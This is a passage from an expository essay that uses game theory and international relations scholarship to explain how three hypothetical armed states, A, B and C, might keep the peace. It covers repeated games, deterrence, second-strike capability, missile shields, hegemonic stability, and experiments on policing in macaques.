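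Doubt about the other player explains much of this. The threshold assumes that A knows B will cooperate until provoked. Suppose instead that A must choose between grim trigger and always attacking, and thinks B follows one of these two strategies. The table shows how sure A must be that B follows grim trigger before A should follow it too. The last column adds a first-strike advantage, which lowers *S* to −10.

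| Discount factor | Confidence needed if *S* = 0 | Confidence needed if *S* = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 41% |

Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which restraint is best for A only if A trusts B enough. The danger of a first strike greatly raises the trust A needs, but the threshold formula leaves this danger out because it doesn't include *S*.

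The experiments support this. People cooperate less when they lose more by cooperating with someone who doesn't, even if the threshold stays the same. They cooperate more when cooperation is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to follow either strategy. In such games, 56 per cent of people cooperated in the opening round of their seventh game, compared with 16 per cent in the other games. Cooperation rates were high only when even a fairly distrustful player would have been better off cooperating.

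The players also punished defection, as the theory requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare estimates for 17 experimental conditions, and in 15 of them, always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most of the strategies.

These results support the view that repeated dealing can sustain cooperation, but they are less encouraging for A, B and C. The students learned by starting again with new partners after each failure, and those whose last partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to do so themselves. A, B and C have advantages that the students lacked, such as ambassadors, written treaties and the experience of other countries. But if their first attempt ends in a war that destroys one of them, the three will have no chance to try again with what they learned.

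### Who gains more

The tournaments and experiments reward players for their own points, however many the other player gets. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco objected that states also have to consider who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy. Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. Its success may therefore not persuade a state that worries about falling behind.

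Grieco expressed the idea in a formula. If a state's own payoff is *V* and its partner's is *W*, the value that the state places on the outcome is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *k* measures how much it minds a gap. If A and B gain equally, the gap is zero and peace is still worth 3 points to each. But a lone attack now brings the attacker a lead as well as a prize. When *k* is 1, this raises the discount factor needed for grim trigger from 0.5 to 0.78. Unequal gains are harder to deal with. Suppose that a trade agreement would give A 3 points and B 5, while without it each would get 1. If *k* is above 1, A refuses the agreement, even though it would triple A's own payoff, and no amount of patience changes its mind.

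Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that theorists need not assume states care about gaps in gains for their own sake. The states in his model care only about their own payoffs, but one that gains more today may be able to use the advantage to attack tomorrow. If an attacker would lose little enough by fighting, the other state's relative loss now becomes an absolute loss later, which gives it good reason to refuse the deal. The same unequal gains are harmless, and the states can cooperate, when war is too destructive to be worth fighting.

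Powell's answer seems better, because it explains why a country might worry about one neighbour's growth and welcome another's. It also makes the dispute depend on military facts. A should worry about B gaining more if B could use the extra income to build enough missiles to destroy A's before A could launch them, but not if A could still devastate B in return. A third party weakens Grieco's objection further, because if A and B refuse to trade when neither will let the other gain more, both fall behind C.

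### Escalation by small steps

Another objection is that grim trigger answers any violation with permanent conflict, but a real government might be unwilling or unable to start a war over a cyberattack. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that small steps helped with this problem, because a party that answers the first few minor provocations shows that it will answer later ones too, which makes its threats easier to believe.

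Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018), in *Escalating games*, show how small steps can instead destroy a peace that would otherwise hold. In their example, peace is worth 0 to each side, a side that attacks alone gains 2 points, and each side loses 3 if both attack. Grim trigger keeps the peace if the discount factor is at least 0.4. They then add a minor attack, which gains 1 point if the other side does nothing and loses each side 1 point if both do it. If each side may answer a minor attack only with another minor attack, a side that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 point every year afterwards, which is worthwhile whenever the discount factor is below 0.5.

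A country that moves from mutual minor attacks to a full attack gains 2 points at once and then loses 2 points a year, so this step is also worthwhile if its discount factor is below 0.5. Two countries with a discount factor of 0.45 would keep the peace if the only alternative were full conflict. If they can also make minor attacks, they reach full conflict in two steps, each of which looks worthwhile when they take it.

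Dubovik and Parakhonyak prove that patience is not always enough to keep the peace. However close to 1 the discount factor is, there is a game with enough steps in which full conflict is the only lasting outcome where both sides behave alike. The proof depends on a strict rule of retaliation, under which each side repeats the most aggressive action that either took in the last round. Each side therefore never goes further than the offence and never de-escalates. Allowing a punishment to exceed the offence by a fixed number of steps still doesn't secure peace if the game has enough steps.

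But the result doesn't apply to every ladder of escalation. If costs and gains rise evenly from step to step, the original threshold still holds. A large jump in cost between two levels can also stop escalation there, if the parties are patient enough. The danger arises when small offences bring disproportionately large gains. In earlier work on games with a continuous range of actions, the economists Friedman and Samuelson found that small punishments can keep the peace if they are proportional to what the cheat gained. A treaty among A, B and C should therefore base the penalty for a minor violation on how much the offender gains, even if the act looks trivial.

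### Why the peace that results is an armed one

Suppose A, B and C overcome these difficulties, so that they are patient, punish small offences properly and trust one another to retaliate. They might then hope to use the threat of renewed conflict to get rid of their missiles altogether. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, warned against drawing such conclusions from simple games. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that better models of enforcement would help explain why states cooperate more easily in some areas than in others.

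Fearon's model of two armed states provides such an explanation. The states can agree to limit their military competition, but only as far as what he calls a "war constraint" allows, because below a certain level of arms either state could gain by suddenly arming and attacking. The threat to withdraw future cooperation can't prevent this, since a victim that has lost the war may be unable to carry it out. In a trade dispute, by contrast, the injured side can still raise its tariffs.

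An example with invented numbers shows why the limit can't be zero. Suppose any country can build 20 missiles before its neighbours notice, and an attacker with three times as many missiles as its victim can destroy all the victim's missiles on the ground. Any limit above 10 is then safe. If the treaty allows 5 missiles each, a country that cheats can reach 25, which is more than enough to disarm a neighbour with 5. If it allows 15, the cheating country can reach only 35, and it would need 45 to disarm a neighbour.

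Fearon finds that the cost of those missiles adds to the danger. When A arms to deter B, the cost makes peace less valuable to A, so A has less to lose by attacking. B then needs more arms to deter A, which makes peace less valuable to B as well. This can happen even if neither state doubts the other's intentions. Fearon's states arm because each would gain by attacking an unarmed neighbour, so the reassurance that helps in a stag hunt would help them much less.

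Fearon's model has only two states, and a third can raise the safe limit. In the missile example, if B and C cheat together under a limit of 15, they will have 70 missiles between them, more than enough to disarm A. To be safe from both neighbours at once, each country needs more than 40 missiles, four times the number that would protect it from one. If inspectors caught any country that had built more than 5 extra missiles, a limit just above 10 would be enough even against two neighbours acting together.

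## The view that fear of retaliation keeps the peace

On a third view, the missiles that A, B and C can't safely give up are what keep the peace. When countries deal with each other repeatedly, one that cheats risks losing future cooperation, but this matters only to a country that values the future. An attacker that expects retaliation faces ruin within hours, so even a government with no patience, no trade and no goodwill towards its neighbours would still have a reason to hold back.

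The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for this view. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) separates deterrence from defence. Defence discourages an attack by making it hard to carry out, as France hoped its Maginot Line of forts would. Deterrence discourages even an easy attack by threatening the attacker with more harm than it could gain.

### Fear of being struck first

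Weapons create a danger of their own before they can deter anyone. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But either may fire in self-defence because he suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot.

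Schelling built a model to check whether such fears feed on each other until a slight suspicion becomes a strong one, and found that they don't. Each side has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake, and both sides know both chances. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5.

If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both take this risk into account and still choose to hold back. If each has an 80 per cent chance, both choose to attack. If the chance is 80 per cent for one side and 20 per cent for the other, the more reliable side attacks in self-defence, and the other attacks because it foresees this. Mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk until the chance passes 50 per cent, when war becomes certain. Doubts among A, B and C could therefore grow for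 years without visible effect, until a small further increase set off a war.

The threat of retaliation can make a party hold back even when it thinks an attack is likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lasting peace is worth 10 to party A, striking alone 8, both sides striking 2 and being the only one struck 0. If *q* is the chance that party B strikes, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) to A and striking is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so striking is better once *q* is above 50 per cent. Now suppose that each side can hit back hard after an attack, so that striking alone is worth only 1 and both striking 0.5. Striking is then better for A only if *q* is above about 95 per cent. The threshold rises because A gains less by striking, even if it trusts B no more than before.

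### Surviving the first blow

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate devastatingly. A country can have an enormous arsenal and still lack this ability. Schelling illustrates the problem with the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but didn't ensure that both would die, so whoever shot first had the advantage. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by shooting first. He concludes that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

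Fifty missiles parked in the open may therefore protect A less well than five in a submarine that nobody can find. The fifty may even make an attack more likely, because B can destroy them by moving first and knows that A is under pressure to use them before that happens. So A should want B's missiles to be safe too. Schelling thinks that a country should sometimes pay to improve its enemy's warning system, or visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

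A low treaty limit makes cheating more rewarding, as the earlier missile example showed, but when missiles are vulnerable it can be dangerous even if nobody cheats. Schelling warned that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice about limiting missile numbers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of A's, and that A needs 20 survivors to deter B. If a treaty allows 30 missiles each, B can fire all 30 and expect to leave A with 15, too few to deter it. The higher limit of 100 each is safer because B can then expect to leave A with 50.

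A secure ability to retaliate also eases what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion. The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Missile submarines largely avoid this problem, because one side's submarine missiles are of little use for destroying the other's. Each side can build as many as it thinks it needs without giving the other a military reason to respond. Accurate land-based missiles are more troubling, because they can be used either to retaliate or to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground.

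This kind of security can also be cheap. Jervis estimated in 1978 that the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. The rivals in Hirshleifer's model spent far more because they were competing to take things from one another, which requires matching a rival's effort. A country that only wants to punish an attacker can stop building weapons once it has enough to do so.

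A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can also choose to launch them at the first sign of one. A more sensitive warning system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. In Schelling's model, when each side sets its own level of alert, both end up more likely to attack by mistake than either would like, because neither takes account of the danger that its false alarms pose to the other. Both would gain by agreeing to wait for better evidence, but inspectors can't verify how long a general will wait in a future emergency. A country has less need to launch quickly if its missiles can survive an attack.

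### Why nuclear weapons might make states cautious

Waltz thinks that governments take more care when a mistake would do them more harm. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and little information because they expected an easy victory. He argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful in the Cuban missile crisis because they had little to gain and might lose everything.

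He adds that deterrence removes some of the reasons for fighting. A country that can devastate any invader doesn't need to conquer its neighbours to gain a buffer. Its threats are also easy to believe when its own territory is at stake, because people usually care more about keeping their homeland than an attacker does about taking it. And governments are less likely to misjudge who is stronger, because one side's better missiles don't make the other side's useless, whereas a new type of British battleship made older battleships obsolete in 1906.

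Waltz accepts that nuclear states may still fight, but he expects them to fight for small stakes and to draw back before the fighting escalates. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of the debate he started, reports that he even thought a few well-chosen nuclear strikes would probably end a war quickly. This is the least convincing part of his case because it depends on a government reading a nuclear explosion as a signal to stop, when it may have minutes to decide and no reliable way to talk to the other side.

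A more basic difficulty is that retaliation may be pointless by the time it is due. If B has already destroyed A's cities, destroying B's won't bring them back, so B might doubt that A would retaliate. The political scientist Frank Zagare (2023) regards classical deterrence theory as logically inconsistent. With Marc Kilgour, he developed an alternative in which the parties are always rational, which would include when they have to carry out a threat. In their theory, war is unavoidable under some conditions, and minor conflicts and attacks on a country's allies are especially hard to deter.

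Schelling argues that a threat can deter even if it is not certain to be carried out. No government fully controls what it does in a crisis, because its officials disagree, it has to delegate some decisions, and secrecy limits how much it can prepare. A country that fights even a limited war therefore creates some risk of a general war that nobody chose, and that risk can deter its opponent. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* applies this idea to two states that dispute something valuable but not worth a deliberate nuclear attack. They may fight over it with conventional forces, and the forces they choose affect both who would win and how likely the war is to turn nuclear.

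### When more weapons help and when they hurt

If fear of retaliation keeps the peace, more destructive weapons should make peace safer. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) found that this depends on what the parties know about each other. They distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a country gains by attacking a neighbour that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is what it gains by attacking a neighbour that is attacking anyway, compared with not fighting back.

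Suppose first that A and B both know exactly what peace is worth. Then only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as neither gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. More weapons on both sides always help keep the peace, because they make war worse for the attacker too.

If each country makes its own estimate of what peace is worth and can't see the other's, the result changes even when both estimates are almost perfect. When a country's estimate is so low that it is on the verge of attacking, its neighbour's estimate is about as likely to be slightly lower as slightly higher, so the neighbour has a roughly even chance of attacking. Peace between equally armed countries therefore survives only if holding back is the better choice against a neighbour that is as likely to attack as not.

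In the earlier illustration, that means the dividing line has to be above 50 per cent. Without retaliation it was exactly 50, so peace was on the edge of collapse. Retaliation raised it to 95. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows what happens as both sides acquire more weapons while the value of peace stays at 10.

| Weapons on each side | Attack alone | Both attack | Be attacked | Attack if the other's chance of attacking is above |
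|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 7 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| More | 6 | 1 | −5 | 40% |
| Enough to ruin everyone | −20 | −21 | −22 | 97% |

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, moving from few weapons to more makes an unprovoked attack less attractive but peace impossible to sustain, because the extra weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker. Once there are enough weapons to ruin everyone, striking first gives little advantage, and peace is safer than it was with few weapons. They suggest that this may be why many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct war between the superpowers but blame automatic rifles for feeding civil wars in Africa. Both beliefs are consistent with the model, though it doesn't test them.

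A middle position is also the worst in Trager's model, which varies the advantage of attack over defence instead of the number of weapons. When attackers have a great advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. When the advantage is moderate, countries must arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that still occur are longer and more destructive. If A, B and C are expanding their arsenals, the dangerous period may therefore come partway through the buildup.

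Uncertainty can also make unequal strength less dangerous. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a much stronger country has little to fear from a surprise attack, and its weak neighbour gains little by launching one, so neither has much reason to preempt. The weak country still needs enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unprofitable.

### Why a shield can weaken peace

A missile shield can endanger the peace even though it can't kill anyone. In the illustration, retaliation kept the peace by reducing the value of striking alone from 8 to 1, and a shield that stopped most of the returning missiles would push that value back up. Jervis calls this a reversal of common sense, because the offensive weapons are the ones that protect a country's people. This is why some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities, which make it safer to start a war, but favoured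 them around missile fields, where they make it harder for an attacker to escape retaliation.

After the United States began to deploy a missile defence system in 2002, Russia and China condemned it as destabilising. American officials replied that it would only reduce the damage from an incoming strike. Chassang and Padró i Miquel examined the dispute in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008). If the two sides know everything about each other, one side's shield always makes peace harder to sustain. If they are uncertain, the shield also gives its owner less reason to strike preemptively, so it could make peace either easier or harder to sustain.

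Patience makes a one-sided shield more dangerous, unless the shield is far more useful to the victim of a surprise attack than to anyone else. How much the shield reduces the need for preemption depends on the first exchange of a war, but it protects an aggressor for as long as the war lasts, and a patient country gives more weight to those later years. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience helped to sustain cooperation.

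Their argument assumes that an attack leads to permanent conflict. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, object that countries with large nuclear arsenals would destroy each other long before a war could become permanent. In their own model, both sides punish each other once and then return to peace. Equal shields don't change the conditions for peace, but unequal shields make peace harder to sustain because the better protected country is more tempted to strike. A single round of nuclear punishment might also destroy both sides, but both models lead to the same advice. If A builds a shield, it should worry about how B and C will respond, and it might be safer if they had shields too.

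### Who controls the weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks Waltz is wrong to treat each country as a single mind. In a later book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which shares its main title with Waltz's essay, Waltz contends that new nuclear states will use their weapons to deter threats, and Sagan replies that such states lack adequate control over them. According to Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, pessimists of this kind start from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, and don't claim that national leaders are irrational.

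Sagan argues that deterrence has three practical requirements. A country must not attack while its rival's arsenal is still small, both must build forces that can survive an attack, and neither must launch by accident or without authority. Military organisations can fail at any of these. Officers who think war is coming may prefer to fight it early. A service may prefer to spend money on more missiles than on hiding the ones it has, and its routines may reveal where they are.

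Waltz replies that the prospect of ruin disciplines everyone, weak states above all. But he and Sagan are partly answering different questions. Waltz explains why a government would want to avoid nuclear war, and Sagan asks whether its organisations will do what it wants. Both could be right under Schelling's model, which takes as given the chance that a country attacks by mistake. The threat of retaliation from B's submarines doesn't lower the chance that B attacks by mistake, but it can keep A from panicking about that chance and attacking first.

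*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is a serious problem for Waltz if a single war would end the group, though how serious depends on how often accidents happen. He can't avoid it by assuming perfect control, because a government that had removed every risk of losing control would also have given up what Schelling calls the threat that leaves something to chance.

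### Deterrence among three or more

Waltz himself thought that two great powers were safer than several, because each knows where the danger lies. Among three or more, alliances shift, and it is harder to judge who threatens whom and who will respond. He didn't expect the spread of nuclear weapons to cause this problem, because most of the states acquiring them would lack the resources to become great powers. But A, B and C are equals, so both his confidence in nuclear weapons and his doubts about larger groups apply to them. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, has a similar worry about several regional nuclear rivalries existing at once, and argues that the usual theories of deterrence leave out important parts of the problem.

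A third country raises the number of missiles that each country needs for retaliation, just as it raised the safe treaty limit. If each country felt safe only with as many missiles as the other two had together, at most one of the three could be satisfied. All three can have a second-strike capability at once, but it may be expensive. Against B alone, A needed 40 missiles to be left with 20 after an attack in which each of B's missiles had an even chance of destroying one of A's. If B and C attack together, only a quarter of A's missiles survive, so A needs 80. If A also wants 20 in reserve to deter C after retaliating against B, it needs 160, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. Submarines that nobody can find avoid this race, because a second country searching for them doesn't make them more vulnerable. Waltz makes the related point that the nuclear forces of separate countries "do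 not add up".

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Suppose a missile rises from the middle of the inland sea and destroys A's capital. If A can't tell whether B or C fired it, A may hit the wrong country, and the guilty one will have set its two rivals against each other with one missile. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar, with analysing such "catalytic" wars, which a third party provokes through an act that can't be traced with certainty. The problem changes if countries can see each other's radar screens, since B could then show A that it had not fired. Without some such arrangement, even a perfect second-strike capability may not deter an attacker that expects another country to be blamed.

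C also makes it harder for A and B to relax. Schelling compares them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Both would be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, but a figure in the corridor may be a burglar. Similarly, A and B could agree to wait longer before treating a radar signal as an attack, but the agreement is worth less to each if the signal might be a missile from C.

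C could instead help keep the peace by promising to defend whichever of the other two is attacked first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that such a promise avoids the drawback of a shield, because it helps a victim of aggression without protecting an aggressor. However, C must be able to see who started the war. If it can't, the promise protects its ally whether or not the ally attacked first, and works much like a shield.

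C might also promise to step in later and impose a settlement. If A and B know everything about each other, this promise makes peace harder to sustain, because it shortens the war an attacker has to fear. If they are uncertain about each other, it can help by making a surprise attack less disastrous for the victim. The promise is most useful when the victim's position would keep getting worse as the war went on. When the victim can recover and hit back effectively, a late settlement mostly benefits the attacker.

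C might not keep these promises. Waltz agreed with the French president Charles de Gaulle that nuclear weapons make alliances obsolete at this level, since using them on another country's behalf might be suicide. If B attacks A and still has missiles that could destroy C, C has a strong reason to conclude that it can't tell who started the war, which would give it an excuse not to act.

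## The view that one dominant member keeps the peace

C looks for an excuse not to help A because helping would mean taking a grave risk for a modest gain. A country much stronger than its neighbours would risk less by stepping in, and if it had more to lose from disorder, it would also gain more. Political scientists call such a dominant member a hegemon, and hegemonic stability theory holds that order among states depends on having one. Unlike Hobbes's ruler, a hegemon has no authority over the others, and they keep their weapons. It polices them because the benefits to itself outweigh the risks.

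### Why the strongest might pay for everyone

The reasoning behind this view comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone benefits from order whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each country would like the others to pay. Suppose that patrols and the occasional punishment of an attacker cost 20 units a year, and that the resulting order raises every country's income by a tenth. The table shows three ways of dividing a total income of 300 units among A, B and C.

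| Incomes of A, B and C | Gains from order | Who has reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 10, 10, 10 | Nobody alone |
| 240, 30, 30 | 24, 3, 3 | A alone |
| 120, 120, 60 | 12, 12, 6 | A and B, if they split the bill |

Order is worth a total of 30 in every row, which is more than it costs. But a single country gains enough to pay the full cost only when A has an income of 240. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". B and C then get order for free, which led him to remark that in these groups the small tend to exploit the great.

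A can use its arms to remove both the temptation to attack and the fear of being attacked. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B gained 5 points by attacking a peaceful C and 3 by holding back. If A takes 3 points from any unprovoked attacker, attacking a peaceful C earns B only 2. B may still worry that C will attack first and leave it with nothing. Suppose A also defends victims well enough that a country attacked while holding back keeps 2 points. Fighting back would leave B with 1, so B now does better by holding back whatever C does. This requires A to be willing both to punish attackers and to defend victims, and B and C to believe that it will.

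### From the Depression to a single superpower

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied a version of this idea to the 1930s. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump was so deep and long because Britain was no longer able to steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, some country had to keep its markets open to goods that others couldn't sell, keep lending abroad when private lenders stopped, and rescue banks in a panic. He thought a single country had to do all this, because several would each wait for the others to act.

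Kindleberger wrote about trade and money. Robert Gilpin extended the argument to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the winner of a great war writes rules that suit it, and weaker states go along partly from fear and partly because they also benefit. Britain wrote such rules after defeating Napoleon, and the United States did so after 1945. Gilpin's account is harsher than Kindleberger's because the hegemon provides order chiefly for its own advantage.

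*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that the "unipolar" world left by the Soviet Union's collapse, with the United States as the only superpower, was durable and peaceful. Many scholars had expected it to be short-lived and violent. In Wohlforth's view, the United States was so far ahead that no other state could contest its leadership, which removed the rivalry behind many of the worst wars in history. Weaker states also had little reason to risk forming a coalition against it. The likely challengers were close together in Europe and Asia, so any that armed would alarm its neighbours long before it threatened the United States. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw from abroad.

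Three years later, in *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) argued that the American lead had grown since the columnist Charles Krauthammer claimed that the world had entered a "unipolar moment", because Russia's decline had accelerated and Japan had stagnated. But A, B and C lack America's geographical advantage. A shares a small sea with both its neighbours, and whatever it builds to police them is within range of their capitals.

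### Whether order needs its founder

By the late 1970s American dominance seemed to be fading, yet governments were coordinating their policies through institutions more than before. This puzzled Keohane, and part of his answer came from hearing Kindleberger talk about transaction costs at a conference. These are the burdens of finding partners, striking bargains and checking that people keep them. In *After Hegemony* Keohane argued that founding an institution is much harder than keeping one, so a hegemon may be needed to found it. Once the inspectors, meetings and rules exist, the members will keep using them even if they no longer suit anyone perfectly, because starting again would be harder.

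If A had set up a joint inspection service on the inland sea when it was strong, B and C might therefore go on funding it after A declined. This is a real objection to the claim that order ends when its hegemon declines, but it is weaker against the claim that peace ends then, because Keohane's main cases were economic arrangements among wealthy countries, most of them allies still under American military protection. Inspectors can report that B is building missiles, but someone else has to act on the report.

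Duncan Snidal made a different objection to the theory in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He doubted that a hegemon would keep providing order for everyone at its own expense when it was strong enough to make the others contribute, or to deny the benefits to those who refused. A might demand more from B and C for protection than it was worth to them. Snidal also denied that cooperation must end when a hegemon declines, since a few middling powers may sustain it together.

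In the last row of the table, neither A nor B will contribute 20 for a gain of 12, but each will contribute 10 if the other does too. Neither can leave the work to the other, because if either stops contributing, order collapses and the one that stopped loses 12 and saves only 10. B may therefore start contributing only after A becomes too weak to do everything. But neither will contribute if it doubts that the other will. This makes the arrangement a stag hunt, which a lone hegemon avoids.

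Li, Morse and colleagues (2017), in *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments*, prove a result that supports Snidal on a military version of the question. In their game, countries divide their power between opposing enemies and protecting themselves and their friends. If the combined power of a set of mutual friends at least equals that of all their enemies, every one of them survives in every equilibrium. If it is less, having a friend may not help. In their example, a country with 6 units of power faces an enemy with 9 and has a friend with 3, just enough to save it, but the friend needs all its power to protect itself from another enemy with 3. A and B could therefore take the place of a hegemon, provided that they were friends and neither faced a threat elsewhere.

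### The wars of a sole superpower

Snidal and Keohane argued that a hegemon may be unnecessary. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, argued that having one doesn't bring peace. He noted that Wohlforth's "stability" requires a distribution of power to be both lasting and peaceful, and he treated the two separately. By his count, the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

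Monteiro's explanation is that the superpower must choose between disengagement and frequent conflict. If it withdraws from a region, nothing restrains the states there from fighting one another. If it stays involved, some weaker states will refuse to accommodate it. During the Cold War such a state could seek protection from the other superpower, but now it has no sponsor. Monteiro calls this extreme self-help, in which the weak state tries to change its position by whatever means it has. A nuclear weapon is an obvious means, and the superpower may fight to stop the weak state from getting one.

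In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that American preponderance could last. His reason is that major powers with nuclear weapons can feel secure without matching American strength, so they don't need to build a rival bloc. He adds that how long the superpower's lead lasts and what kind of wars occur both depend on its strategy.

Wohlforth's and Monteiro's views are closer than they seem. In all thirteen years of war, the United States fought much weaker opponents, and no two great powers fought each other, as Wohlforth expected. That can comfort someone worried about a world war, but it offers much less comfort to B and C. If A dominates the inland sea, they are the weak states, and any wars of the kind Monteiro describes would be fought on their territory.

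### Two models with opposite results

Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, consider the case where every country is hostile to every other. Their game resembles that of Li and colleagues. Each country wants first to stay out of danger, and second to have as many friends as possible out of danger and as few enemies as possible safe. Since no country has friends in this case, a country's position is its own power minus the power that others aim at it. The country is safe if the result is above zero, "precarious" if it is zero, and in danger if it is below zero.

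Suppose A has 10 units of power, B has 4 and C has 3. If B and C aim everything they have at A, A is still 3 above zero. A can aim 4 at B and 3 at C, which keeps both from rising above zero, and it will do so because it wants no enemy to be safe. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever one country has more power than all the rest combined, it is the only safe country in every equilibrium.

If the three instead have 5, 4 and 3, A and B can aim 3 units at each other, A and C can aim 2, and B and C can aim 1, which leaves everyone at exactly zero. When no country outweighs the rest combined, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody is safe, and no distribution of power can make all of them safe. Dominance therefore makes only the dominant country safe. The others need not be destroyed, because the game always has an equilibrium in which nobody falls below zero, but they have no margin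 of safety.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the wider game, which includes friends as well as enemies, against the Second World War. Their calculations correctly predicted whether a country would have war on its territory the following year about 77 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the game identifies which countries are exposed to attack, but it doesn't test the theorem about dominance, because the countries of 1940 had allies and none outweighed all the others.

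*Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Majeski, 2004) gives a much more favourable picture of unequal power. Majeski ran a simulation in which he placed sixty agents at random on a grid of 400 cells, and each played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with its immediate neighbours. Agents that did well reproduced, and those that ran out of points died. At the start, fifty agents always defected and ten cooperated. He tested whether the ten cooperators could take over.

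He gave the cooperators power in one of two forms. Some received higher payoffs than other agents regardless of what happened in a game. Others could refuse to deal with a neighbour that had repeatedly defected, as long as they had more points than that neighbour. The hardest test was for agents that always cooperated and never punished anyone. Across the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, they took over in 20 per cent of runs without power, 50 per cent with higher payoffs and 87 per cent when they could choose partners. Choosing partners helped more than higher payoffs because it spared them long runs of losses while the defectors weakened one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could choose partners took over in 70 per cent of runs, but cooperation later collapsed at least once in most of those runs.

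The two models give different results mainly because they assume the parties want different things. Majeski's agents can gain from one another, while in an all-hostile world each country counts its neighbours' insecurity as a gain. When Majeski tried Deadlock, the game in which both sides prefer conflict to cooperation, neither form of power helped the cooperators at all, which is consistent with the theorem.

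Majeski also gave power only to agents that were already cooperative. His results show that strength helps such agents survive, but not whether a strong party will be cooperative in the first place. Partner choice is the other difficulty in applying his results to A, B and C. A can stop trading with B, but it can't move out of range of B's missiles, and in a group of three it has only one other partner to turn to. Economic sanctions may work roughly as Majeski's refusals do, but refusing to deal with an attacker doesn't stop the attack.

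### Taking the police out of a group of monkeys

Biologists have run an experiment on pigtailed macaques that is similar to removing a superpower for a day, which nobody can do. In *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005) recorded 447 times an animal in a captive group of 84 in Georgia intervened in a fight without taking sides, by approaching, standing between the fighters or threatening both. These interventions calmed or ended the fight 42 per cent of the time. Three adult males and the top-ranking female accounted for most of the successes.

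Policing carried little risk for these four, because the others seldom fought back. Pigtailed macaques silently bare their teeth to animals they accept as superior, and the researchers measured power by counting these signals in peaceful moments. A few animals had far more power than the rest. Their power rested on a general belief that they would win a fight, so they rarely had to fight.

Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, then shut the three males indoors for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days over twenty weeks. Fights became more frequent and more severe, with more biting, and bystanders joined attacks more often. The share of fights followed by friendly contact fell from 25 to 17 per cent. No other animal took over the policing. Nothing comparable happened when a low-ranking female left the group because of illness. Flack, Girvan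 and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, found that the remaining animals also had fewer grooming and play partners while the males were away, after allowing for the loss of the males themselves.

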